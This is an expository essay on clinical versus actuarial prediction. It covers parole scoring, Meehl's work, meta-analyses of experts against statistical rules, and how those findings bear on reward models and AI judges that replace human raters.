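# Clinical versus actuarial prediction and the case for replacing human raters with models

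## Experts, rules, reward models and AI judges

The debate over clinical versus actuarial prediction is about whether an expert or a statistical rule predicts outcomes better when both have the same information about a case. Psychologists have argued about it since the 1950s, mostly over decisions such as parole, psychiatric diagnosis and university admission. It has recently become a practical question for AI developers too, because models now do much of the rating of AI outputs that people used to do.

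A parole case illustrates the two methods. A man is serving a sentence for a robbery he committed at age 30. He had two earlier convictions, one of which led to more than thirty days in custody. He had been free for five years before the robbery and was not on probation or parole at the time. Someone has to predict whether he will break the law again if released.

In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) describe how parole interviewers in Pennsylvania rated prisoners in the late 1970s. The interviewer had reports from prison staff and a case analyst, met the prisoner, and then rated him on four- or five-point scales for his prospects under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of future dangerous crime and potential for assault. The interviewer did not use a formula to turn the reports and interview into ratings.

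In the federal system, an official uses a form to add up a "salient factor score" from six items, under the U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling policy guidelines* (2013). The man in our example gets 1 point for having only two earlier convictions (a clean record would earn 3) and 1 for having only one earlier spell in custody. He gets 3 for having been at least 26 at the time of the offence with few earlier spells in custody, 1 for his years of freedom before it, and 1 for not having been on probation or parole. The last item gives a point to offenders aged 41 or over, so he gets 0. His total is 7 out of 10, a "good" prognosis. For a robbery with no aggravating features, the guidelines then suggest 36 to 48 months in custody before release. If he had scored 5, a "fair" prognosis, they would have suggested 48 to 60 months.

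As of June 2026, the federal regulations in the eCFR, the US government's online edition, still direct the Commission to use the score when it weighs the risk of releasing people sentenced under District of Columbia law.

### The basic terms

The Pennsylvania interviewer was making a clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence in their head and arrives at a forecast. The word "clinical" comes from the debate's origins in psychology, but the term also applies outside medicine. A loan officer who reads a firm's accounts and decides that it will go bankrupt is predicting clinically. A committee can do the same, since Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count case conferences and team discussions as part of the same informal method.

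Mechanical prediction follows a fixed procedure. Its defining feature, as Vrieze (2016) explains to psychology students in *Clinstix*, is that the same data always produce the same result. Any clerk who fills in the federal form correctly for the prisoner in our example will arrive at 7. If an official then lowers the figure because the prisoner seemed evasive, the final prediction is clinical again. The guidelines allow this, stating that "clinical evaluation of risk may override this predictive aid."

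An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule whose weights or rates come from recorded past outcomes. Many mechanical rules are not actuarial. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the example of a tax credit, which depends on fixed thresholds of income and expenses that were not derived from data about what happened to past claimants. The salient factor score was derived from outcome data, and the U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling, Recommitting, and Supervising Federal Prisoners* (2002) calls it "an actuarial device". The researchers who built an early version compared more than sixty facts about released prisoners with what those prisoners went on to do, and kept nine that were associated with success or failure. They also used judgement, dropping some facts that predicted reoffending, such as arrests that never led to a conviction, because it seemed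 wrong to hold them against an individual.

A cue is any piece of information about a case that helps predict its outcome, such as the man's age at the time of the robbery or a law-school applicant's admission test score. The criterion is the true outcome used to score the prediction. For that early version of the parole score, a release counted as a success if, within two years, the person had received no new sentence of sixty days or more and had not gone back to prison for violating parole. Somebody has to choose this definition, and a different choice, such as a five-year limit or counting arrests instead of sentences, would make some correct predictions wrong even though the people released had behaved the same way.

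Validity is how closely predictions follow the criterion, the outcome being predicted, and researchers usually give it as a correlation. A correlation of 1 means that predictions and outcomes line up perfectly, and 0 means that the prediction doesn't help in guessing the outcome, at least with a straight-line formula. If the applicants a law school rates highest tend to earn the best grades later, its ratings have some validity as predictions of grades.

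Reliability is how closely repeated ratings of the same case agree, whether or not they are correct. Researchers can measure it by having two interviewers rate the same file, or by having one interviewer rate it twice, some months apart. High reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, a rule that released every prisoner born on an even-numbered day would be perfectly reliable but useless for predicting who will reoffend.

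Ratings contain two kinds of error, and averaging more ratings reduces only one of them. Suppose an essay deserves 60 marks, but three markers who all favour long essays give it 66, 70 and 74, an average of 70. The scatter around 70 is noise, error that varies from one rating to the next and shrinks when many ratings are averaged. The ten-mark gap between 70 and 60 is shared bias. Adding a hundred markers with the same bias would make the average more precise, but it would still be near 70. A statistical model trained to imitate these markers would also learn to reward length.

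### What makes a comparison fair

The psychologist Paul Meehl set the terms of the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. According to Recht, Meehl had in mind only problems with a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a parolee reoffends or whether a student succeeds in law school, and he thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Dawes and colleagues single out two of Meehl's conditions for the comparison as the most important. The clinician and the rule must work from exactly the same data, and the rule's apparent accuracy must not come from chance features of the cases used to build it.

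The parole example shows the reason for the same-data condition. The interviewer has met the man, and the federal form has no place to record the meeting. If the interviewer predicted better, the advantage might come from something he noticed in the room, and a rule that included that observation might have done just as well. Worse predictions from an expert who had all of the rule's information and more would be much easier to interpret, because a lack of information could not explain them. Grove and Meehl used this asymmetry to decide which studies to count. They accepted comparisons in which the rule's data were a subset of the expert's, and excluded those in which each side had information the other lacked. They also excluded comparisons in which the experts could decline to predict the doubtful cases while the rule had to predict them all.

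The other condition guards against overfitting, which happens when a rule's weights match accidents of the cases that its builders happened to have. The danger grows with the number of cues and falls with the number of cases. Let *R*² be the share of the variation in outcomes that a rule seems to account for, with *k* cues and *n* cases. If none of the cues had any connection with the outcome, fitting the weights would still produce an *R*² of about *k*/(*n* − 1) by luck. Dawes and colleagues describe a standard correction that removes this share:

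$$R^2_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{R^2 - \frac{k}{n-1}}{1 - \frac{k}{n-1}}$$

With 20 cues and 101 cases, chance alone produces an expected *R*² of 0.20. Correcting for this reduces an apparent *R*² of 0.36 to (0.36 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.20. The rule's validity, expressed as a correlation, falls from an apparent 0.60 to about 0.45.

The more direct remedy is to score the rule on cases that its builders did not use to set the weights. A researcher can also fix the weights in advance, for instance by giving one point for each favourable fact, or use so many cases that luck hardly matters. In a passage that Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl concedes that in some of the studies he used as evidence, the weights came from the same group whose outcomes the rule was supposed to predict. Experts also need to be tested on new cases, because a psychiatrist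 who already knows how a case ended is not predicting its outcome.

### Collecting information and combining it

Meehl's argument concerns only how data are combined, not how they are gathered. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, call the difference between the two his "crucial distinction". People often misread him as claiming that tests and records are better evidence than interviews and impressions.

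Either method can use either kind of evidence. A psychologist can read a page of test scores and form an impression, or put the same scores into an equation. Grove and Meehl also accept formulas that include softer evidence, such as a skilled clinician's rating or a nurse's note that a patient seemed "withdrawn". Somebody still has to talk to the patient and notice the withdrawal, and a person may well do that best. The dispute is over how to combine that note with a dozen other facts into one forecast.

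Grove and Meehl reject the popular reply that good practitioners use both methods and so don't need to choose between them. In their example, an equation predicts that a dental-school applicant named Jones will do well, while the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that he will do badly. The school cannot both admit and reject him, so it has to know which method is more often right when they disagree.

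Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that the line between collecting information and combining it is not always sharp. An expert's overall impression of a case could be a cue to enter into the formula, or the expert may already have combined the cues in forming it. They point out that humans have already coded nearly every input to a statistical rule in some way, and they do not claim to know exactly where coding stops. This matters more for AI systems, which take in whole texts and do their own coding.

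### Why people rate AI outputs, and what now stands in for them

A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. That training alone does not make it good at answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows how one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and some remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

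Part of that further training depends on human ratings. Developers want answers that are helpful, clear and suitably toned. Nobody has managed to write a formula for those qualities, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. So developers collect many such preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. During this last stage, the reward model rates the answers, so people no longer have to read each new one. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", meaning that it stands in for what the developers want and may differ from it.

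An AI judge replaces the rater more directly. It is a language model that receives an answer and written instructions for assessing it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats, in which the judge gives one answer a mark from 1 to 10, chooses the better of two answers, or marks an answer against a reference answer. AI judges are attractive because they are cheaper and faster than human raters. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with a coaching program for dental hygiene, warns that a consistent judge does not necessarily agree with people, so the distinction between reliability and validity applies to AI judges too.

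### Three kinds of substitute

Whether a model should replace human raters depends a great deal on what its builders fitted it to. Recht comes close to treating all of these models as the old actuarial rule with more computing power when he writes that people later called Meehl's actuarial methods machine learning and now call them AI. That is a fair enough description of the mathematics, but it doesn't distinguish models by what they were fitted to.

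Developers can fit a model to outcomes, as with the parole score, or to the judgements of the person it replaces. Psychologists call the second approach bootstrapping (it is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name), and Lewis Goldberg made it well known by building models of clinicians' diagnoses. Developers can also give instructions to a general-purpose model without fitting it to outcomes or judgements for the task.

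| Substitute for the human rater | What its builders fitted it to | Example outside AI | AI system that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial rule | Recorded outcomes | The salient factor score | A scoring model trained on checked results, such as whether a program passed its tests |
| Model of the rater | The rater's own judgements | A formula that imitates an admissions committee's ratings | A reward model trained on human preferences |
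| General model | Neither, for this task | Nothing close; perhaps a well-read outsider with a marking guide | An AI judge used without further training |

Real systems do not always fit a single category. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system whose developers further trained an AI judge on human judgements of the same kind of output, so the judge is partly a model of the raters. Even an AI judge without such training has usually learned something from human preferences about other material. When a program can check an answer, as with a sum, it measures the criterion directly and does not need to predict it.

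A reward model also differs from Goldberg's models in that it normally imitates the pooled preferences of many people. An AI judge may not be mechanical at all, because developers often set language models to choose words partly at random. The same judge may therefore give the same answer a different mark the second time, as a human examiner might.

In studies since Meehl's book, actuarial rules have mostly matched or beaten experts, and models of experts have often beaten the experts they imitate. Some of these findings may not hold for reward models and AI judges. A parole rule uses cues recorded by a clerk, and its predictions can be checked against whether the parolee reoffends. A model that rates answers has to extract its own cues from the text, and for many answers nobody records an outcome, so its ratings can only be checked against other ratings.

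## Why a rule should beat an expert when both are scored on average

Recht argues that once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success, statistical rules beat experts almost by definition. The proof takes only a little algebra. A more familiar explanation is that simple rules succeed because experts get tired, forget things and see patterns that aren't there.

### Grouping identical cases

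Take *N* people. For each person *i*, a forecaster sees some data $x_i$ and makes a prediction $p_i$. The outcome $y_i$ is then 1 if the event happens (the person reoffends, say) and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring function *S*(*p*, *y*), chosen in advance, gives each prediction a mark. It might count mistakes, add up the costs of wrong decisions or grade a stated probability. If lower marks are better, the forecaster wants the smallest possible average:

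$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S(p_i, y_i)$$

The next step is to put people with identical data into the same group. In the parole example, one group might contain everyone with the same answers to all six items on the federal form. A mechanical rule has to give everyone in a group the same prediction, *p*(*x*). Let $n_x$ be the number of people in the group and $q_x$ the share of them for whom the event happened. The average score then becomes a sum over groups:

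$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{x} \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big]$$

The bracket is the average score within one group. It contains the group's prediction, its outcome rate and the scoring function, and nothing about any individual. Each group's prediction affects only its own bracket, so the forecaster can minimise each bracket separately. The best prediction for a group therefore depends only on its outcome rate and the scoring function.

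Nobody knows these rates before the outcomes occur. The natural estimate is the rate among similar people in the past, which an actuarial table records. An expert working from the same data can at best match the true rate for each group. To do better, she would have to tell members of the same group apart, which she can't do from those data.

The Brier score, a common way to grade probability forecasts, shows how this works. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, $(p-y)^2$, so the average within a group is:

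$$q(p-1)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the other term is zero only when *p* = *q*, so the best forecast is the group's outcome rate. The same is true of every "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster does best by stating the true probability.

The best prediction depends on how it is scored. If the score only counts correct yes-or-no answers, the best policy is to say "yes" for every group with a rate above one half, so a 95% group gets the same answer as a 55% group. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that studies of how often doctors and formulas correctly predict an illness therefore reveal little about which assigns better probabilities.

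### What noise costs and what extra information earns

In a group where 70% of people reoffend, a rule that always predicts 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose an expert predicts 0.9 for half of the group and 0.5 for the other half, and her choice is unrelated to who reoffends. Her forecasts also average 0.7, but each is 0.2 away from the true rate. This noise alone worsens her score by 0.2² = 0.04, to 0.25. If many such experts forecast each case independently, their average would be close to 0.7, which would remove most of the added error.

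Suppose instead that 90% of the people she rates at 0.9 reoffend, and 50% of those she rates at 0.5 do. She scores 0.09 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, for an average of 0.17, which beats the rule. Her forecasts are the same as before, but now they reflect a real difference that the recorded data missed.

Most experts presumably fall somewhere in between. If the true rates in the two halves are 0.7 + *d* and 0.7 − *d*, her score is 0.25 − 0.4*d*. She ties with the rule when *d* is 0.1, that is, when the real differences between people are half as large as she claims.

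| Share who reoffend when she says 0.9 / 0.5 | Rule that always says 0.7 | Expert | Rule that also uses her call as a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 80% / 60% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 90% / 50% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The last column applies if the rule's builders know how often people reoffend after each of her two possible predictions. In the middle row, she ties with the simple rule, but a rule that uses her prediction as an input beats both.

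The gain also depends on the scoring function. If the score only counts correct yes-or-no answers, saying "yes" to everyone is right 70% of the time. The expert in the bottom row can't improve on that, even though her knowledge is real. She is right for 90% of the people in one half and, whatever she answers, for 50% of those in the other, which also averages 70%.

An expert can know something a rule lacks and still score worse on average. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for such knowledge. The test pairs cases with the same or nearly the same recorded data, then uses a coin toss for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions. Repeating this produces many shuffled sets of predictions. If the expert knew nothing beyond the recorded data, her real predictions should score about as well as the shuffled ones. If they beat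 nearly all of the shuffled sets, she was probably using other information.

One study tested whether emergency doctors had information that a rule lacked when they decided whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the gut. The rule, a standard nine-input risk score called the Glasgow-Blatchford score, was arguably more accurate than the doctors. But the test gave strong evidence that the doctors did have information the score lacked, which comparing accuracy alone would have missed.

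In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues sorted 2,893 of these patients into groups with identical values on all nine inputs. They found signs that, within groups, doctors were more likely to admit the patients who went on to have an adverse event. The doctors' decisions also predicted adverse events among patients with the same total score, for most scores. But most of the 669 groups had only a handful of patients, so the researchers could not tell which patients benefited most from a doctor's opinion.

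Small groups are a problem for the rule as well. Estimating a rate from *n* past cases adds, on average, *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* to the Brier score. With a true rate of 70% and five past cases, that is 0.042, so a table based on those five would score about 0.252, slightly worse than the expert who guessed at random between 0.9 and 0.5. The number of groups also grows quickly. Grove and Meehl note that ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 of them. Practical rules add up points or fit an equation instead, so that data from similar groups help estimate each group's rate. This works only if the equation suits the problem, which Recht's algebra can't prove.

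### What the argument takes for granted

Meehl's restriction to problems with a short list of possible outcomes matters because a rate can't be calculated without such a list. The early evidence came from a narrow range of problems. In a passage quoted by Pollock, Meehl remarks that all but one of the studies he reviewed in 1954 involved predicting reoffending, recovery from a major psychosis, or success in training or schooling.

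The data also have to be machine-readable, so that a clerk or computer can tell which cases are alike. Grove and Meehl point out that anything in a document can be coded to meet this requirement, for instance by counting the words for aggression in a young offender's file. They admit that coding loses some of a personality's flavour, but ask whether the lost part would have helped anyone predict.

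The case for the rule depends on everyone accepting the average as the measure of success. That measure suits an insurer, who can offset a loss on one policy with gains on others, better than it suits a patient, who has only one case.

Finally, the future has to resemble the past. Recht warns that rules lose accuracy as populations change. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well. An expert's experience also goes out of date, so change doesn't automatically favour the expert.

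### Whether a rate can apply to one person

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying group rates to individuals. In a 1942 monograph on the use of personal documents in psychology, he argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. That delinquent will either reoffend or not, for reasons in his own life, and someone who knew all of those reasons could predict which.

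Allport's perfectly informed observer would always predict 0 or 1, always be right, and get a Brier score of 0. The rule scores 0.21 in the 70% group because it lacks her knowledge, but nobody making these decisions has that knowledge either. Grove and Meehl complain that the objection is persuasive because of an assumption its supporters would never state openly, that someone who studies the individual will know exactly what will happen to him.

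Doctors made a similar complaint about clinical trials, which compare average results in groups of patients. Austin Bradford Hill (1952), in *The clinical trial*, replied that if each patient were truly unique, what had happened to earlier patients could not guide treatment. Clinical experience would then be worthless too, since it consists of remembering earlier patients. I think this decisively answers anyone who rejects rates but trusts experience.

 

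Grove and Meehl make the point with an imaginary patient considering an operation. He asks how often it works and how many people die in surgery, and the doctor replies that he is unique and shouldn't want to be a mere statistic. No sensible patient would accept that answer. They also imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette who can choose a revolver with one live round or one with five. He would be foolish not to care which he picks, even though he will play only once.

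A harder problem is choosing which group to use. Grove and Meehl illustrate it with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. They start with the rate for white men aged 75. A damaged heart valve raises the figure, while walking five miles a day and having quit smoking lower it. Each rate is correct for its own group, and narrower groups fit him better but contain fewer people. No formula determines exactly when to stop narrowing the group, and an expert who compares him with patients she remembers faces the same choice.

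Some of Allport's students disagreed with him. In *Individuality and generalization in the psychology of personality*, Holt (1962) argued that psychologists should give up the "idiographic" approach of trying to understand each person as a unique whole, and keep it for artistic purposes. Yet Grove and Meehl cite Holt's later papers as arguments against using actuarial methods wherever possible, so psychologists who rejected Allport's view did not necessarily favor formulas.

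### Whether the scoring rigs the contest

Recht accepts the algebra but is wary of the lessons people draw from it. He uses "metrical determinism" to mean that choosing a metric also fixes the best action. If the organisers of a contest insist on coded data, a short list of outcomes and an average score, they have already made the problem mechanical, so it is no surprise when a machine solves it, and in that sense he says the game is rigged. A family doctor or trial judge may care about benefits that the score leaves out. *The Irrational Decision* (Recht, 2026) traces this way of thinking to the 1940s, when mathematicians who wanted computers to act as ideal rational agents came to treat every decision as a statistical question of risk.

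Meehl had anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that a clinician might notice something the formula leaves out, such as the broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home. But when a clinician claims that a case is different, or that she feels surer than usual, Meehl would check how often she has been right when she has said so before. In the example above, that means counting how many of the people she rated at 0.9 reoffended. If 90% did, she has found something useful, but if only 70% did, her claim adds nothing to the table's prediction.

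This is a good answer to an expert who claims to predict better than the rule, but not to one who is trying to achieve something else. Suppose a judge releases a man with a poor score because his children would otherwise go into care, and the man reoffends. A tally of predictions would count this as a mistake, even though the judge may have known the risk and accepted it. The scoring function could include the children's welfare, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give it against the risk of another robbery, and that can't be determined from outcome records. Recht's objection therefore doesn't undermine the case for using rules to predict, but it does count against treating a prediction as the whole of a decision.

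### Applying the conditions to AI answers

Developers can keep the list of outcomes short by limiting the answers raters can give. If each rater must choose A or B, the algebra applies directly, with *q* as the share who choose A. But this share can mean different things. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that raters may disagree on principle or interpret an ambiguous instruction differently, so one answer can have several "correct" ratings. Evaluations often merge these into a single "gold label" anyway.

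Which AI judge looks best depends on whether developers score judges against individual raters or against the majority verdict. Suppose 70% of raters call an answer helpful. A judge's best forecast is 0.7 if it is scored against individual raters, but 1 if it is scored against the majority verdict. In the second case, a judge that forecasts 0.7 incurs a squared-error penalty of 0.09, even though it describes the raters accurately.

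A fixed answer key with a short list of outcomes can also leave out a good answer, which builds a mistake into the score. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes an example from a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, where an honest answer is marked wrong because it doesn't make the firm recommendation the key requires. The example is an illustration rather than an experiment.

The data are machine-readable in that a language model can process any text. But almost every long answer is unique, so grouping identical answers would leave each one in its own group, with no past cases from which to estimate a rate. A reward model has to learn which answers to treat as alike. Its accuracy depends on whether it learns the similarities that matter, and Recht's argument doesn't guarantee that it will. Human raters may also have information that isn't in the text. A programmer who runs the code in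 an answer is in the same position as the expert whose 0.9 and 0.5 reflected a real difference.

The argument assumes a mechanical rule, so it also doesn't cover an AI judge that chooses its words partly at random. In an experiment in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges of this kind scored each answer ten times. At least one score in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that answer. This randomness adds the same kind of error as an expert's inconsistency. Developers can reduce it by averaging repeated scores.

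The average of a set of AI ratings is easy to calculate, but it is often unclear what it should measure. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used an AI judge to mark the reasoning behind AI forecasts from 1 to 5. Knowing whether a forecast was right is not enough to decide whether its reasoning deserved a 3 or a 4, so the study compared the judge's marks with those of human raters, who marked the reasoning for 170 events without seeing the judge's marks. The two sets of marks differed by an average of 0.42 of a point, and over 94% of the human marks were within one point of the judge's.

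That is close agreement, though it would be less impressive if most of the marks fell in a narrow range. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that AI judges tend to score generously when they rate one answer at a time, which bunches their scores together. Even perfect agreement would only show that the judge can predict human marks, including any bias the raters share.

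Meehl's check on claimed exceptions has the same problem. If a rater insists that an unpopular answer is right, her past success rate would show whether to believe her, but calculating it requires a record of which answers were right. Agreement among raters is a poor substitute for that record. In another case from *Thumb on the scale*, eight AI systems gave a wrong answer to a question, and an AI system checking the answer key accepted their answer even though the primary source contradicted it.

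The condition that the future resembles the past is also less likely to hold for AI answers than for parole. A prisoner can't change his age at the time of the offence to improve his score, but developers train language models to produce answers that score higher, which changes the answers the reward model has to rate.

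## Studies that pit experts against rules on known outcomes

The algebra shows that an expert with the same data cannot beat the true rates on average, but an actual parole table or grading equation may not come close to those rates. Since the 1920s, researchers have tested such rules against experts by taking cases with recorded outcomes, collecting both predictions for each case, and counting how often the expert and the rule were right.

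### Burgess's parole score

The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl appeared in 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He had the parole outcomes of 3,000 offenders, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and 21 facts about each offender, including the crime, sentence, age and number of earlier offences. Burgess scored each fact 1 if experts considered it a good sign and 0 if not, then added up the points.

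Burgess counted every fact equally, so he had no weights to fit to his cases. He also chose the facts in advance instead of keeping whichever ones happened to predict well. His score therefore largely avoided the overfitting that weakens many later comparisons.

Three prison psychiatrists, who had all 21 facts available, also predicted who would succeed on parole. They were slightly more accurate than the score at predicting success and much less accurate at predicting failure. They left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided, whereas the score gave a prediction for everyone.

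Grove and Meehl regard this as a clear win for the score. But a difference in caution alone can produce a split between successes and failures. Two forecasters could rank 100 parolees in the same order of risk, with one predicting failure for only the riskiest 10 and the other for the riskiest 40. The first forecaster's predictions of failure would come true more often because they cover only the worst risks, while the second's predictions of success would come true more often because they cover only the 60 safest people. The psychiatrists' results look like the second forecaster's. The stronger point against the psychiatrists is that they could skip the cases they found hardest, which should have raised their accuracy on the rest.

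### Meehl's count of wins and ties

By the time Meehl published his book in 1954, he could find about 20 comparisons. He scored each as a win for the rule, a win for the clinician or a tie. He gave the clinicians one win, for a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher. Two years later the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that the study's test statistics were too large, and Grove and Meehl think it should have been a tie, which would leave the clinicians with no wins.

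The book prompted many new comparisons. In studies from the next 15 years, the actuarial method was significantly better about three fifths of the time, and the two methods were about equally accurate in the rest. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should go to the rule because rules usually cost less. This is a sensible way to choose a method, but counting ties as wins for the rule overstates its advantage in accuracy.

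Theodore Sarbin (1943) compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of those figures, plus an interviewer's notes, further test results, a personality inventory and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies, siblings and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed each student themselves. The counsellors and the equation did about equally well for women, but for men the equation accounted for 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades than the counsellors did.

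Phyllis Wittman (1941) compared a 30-item scale with the forecasts of psychiatric staff in predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock treatment. She weighted the items by judgement, guided by earlier research. The staff made their forecasts at a conference before treatment began. The scale was right for 90% of the patients who went into remission, and the staff for 52%. Among patients who didn't improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right for about 81% and the staff for about 45%.

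Many of the 30 items on Wittman's scale were subjective impressions, such as whether a patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic". More objective information therefore does not explain why the scale predicted better than the psychiatrists.

### The 136 studies

A box score counts a study with a tiny gap the same as one with a huge gap. A meta-analysis can take the size of the gap into account because it pools the sizes of the results from many studies. Grove and four colleagues published a large meta-analysis in 2000, and Grove and Meehl had already reported its main results in 1996.

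The researchers looked for studies in English, from the 1920s onwards, that predicted human behaviour or matters of health. They found 136, containing 617 separate comparisons. The outcomes included diagnoses, success in training, parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms. Some of the judges were beginners and others were highly trained medical specialists. In most of the studies, the expert had all the information the rule had and more, and no study gave the rule more information than the expert.

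These studies measured accuracy in different ways, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale. They then took the median difference within each study, so a study with dozens of comparisons counted only once. They treated any difference smaller than 0.1 on this scale as a tie. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to an expert who is right 50% of the time against a rule that is right 60%, or to correlations of 0.50 and 0.57.

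By this standard, the rule did better in 64 studies, the expert did better in 8, and 64 were ties. If experts and rules were equally good, the 72 studies that were not ties should have split roughly evenly. Assuming the studies were independent, the chance of experts doing better in 8 or fewer would be less than one in a hundred billion.

Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, an article for forensic psychologists, gives another common summary of the same meta-analysis, that statistical predictions are about 10% more accurate than clinical ones. This is compatible with ties in almost half of the studies because the range that counts as a tie is wide. If experts had been right 50% of the time and rules 55% of the time in every study, the rules would have been 10% more accurate in relative terms, and all 136 studies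 would have been ties.

The gap also varied a great deal between studies. Suppose that "10% more accurate" means ten percentage points. Rules could reach that average if they were 18 points more accurate in the 64 studies they won, 5 points more accurate in the 64 ties, and 15 points less accurate in the other 8. The average is therefore a poor guide for a particular hospital or parole board, which might gain a lot from a rule or almost nothing.

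The eight studies in which experts did better had no type of outcome, profession or other obvious feature in common, so they did not reveal a field that favours experts, as Grove and Meehl had hoped. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the extra information that the experts had. That is plausible, but eight studies are too few to rule out a small area in which experts do better, and Grove and Meehl admit that their reading depends partly on having expected rules to win.

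### Mental health, hiring and admissions

The 136 studies covered such a wide range of tasks that later researchers looked at narrower fields. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) focused on predictions by mental health practitioners. Its 67 studies, spanning 56 years, yielded 92 effect sizes, or measures of the gap between the two methods. In the 48 effect sizes from the most stringent set of studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. According to Palo Alto University, the advantage was 17% for predictions of violent or criminal behaviour.

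Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence for statistical methods "not overwhelming" and wanted "more temperance on both sides", as Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*.

Hiring and university admissions are a useful test because the experts often know the job or the course well. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 17 studies, with 25 samples of workers or students, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013). They chose comparisons in which the experts and the formula used the same information as far as possible, and the formula never had information that the experts lacked.

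The researchers measured validity as the correlation between predictions and later outcomes. The original researchers had fitted many of the formulas' weights to the same people whose outcomes they were predicting, so Kuncel and colleagues corrected for overfitting in two ways. One correction estimates how well the formula would predict with ideal weights. The other, harsher correction estimates how well the weights from one sample would work on a new group of applicants.

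| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula, uncorrected | Formula, ideal weights | Formula, new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

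The researchers describe the gain for job performance, from a correlation of 0.28 to 0.44, as more than 50%. The formula stays well ahead even after the harsher correction. For advancement at work, though, its lead disappears on new applicants. An employer that fits weights to a small group of staff and never updates them may predict advancement no better than its assessors do. Kuncel and colleagues regard the harsher figures as a lower bound, since employers can improve the weights as they collect more data.

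Before correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, but its lead varied. Sarbin's students appear here as two samples. In one, the correlations were 0.70 for the equation and 0.69 for the counsellors. In the other, they were 0.45 and 0.35, which produces the 8-point difference in explained variation. For job performance, the lead ranged from 0.02 in a sample of 208 managers to 0.43 in a sample of 35 people, where overfitting is a much greater danger.

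The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students. Faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with the students' later results, compared with 0.54 for the formula. This small sample accounts for much of the near-tie in the bottom row of the table. Without it, the experts' average would fall from 0.46 to about 0.38, while the formula's uncorrected average would barely change.

### What made the gap larger or smaller

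In Grove's meta-analysis, experts' experience made little or no difference to how well they did compared with rules, once the researchers allowed for how hard each study's predictions were. Years of professional training made no real difference either. One possible reason is that experts seldom learn how their predictions turned out. A doctor who sends a patient home, or an admissions officer who rejects an applicant, may never hear what happened next.

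Two newer studies suggest that feedback matters. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid (2018), which Viljoen and colleagues describe in their 2021 review, members of the public read descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. But they learned whether each of their 50 predictions was right before making the next one, feedback that practising clinicians almost never get. When Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the test without feedback, the tools did significantly better than the people.

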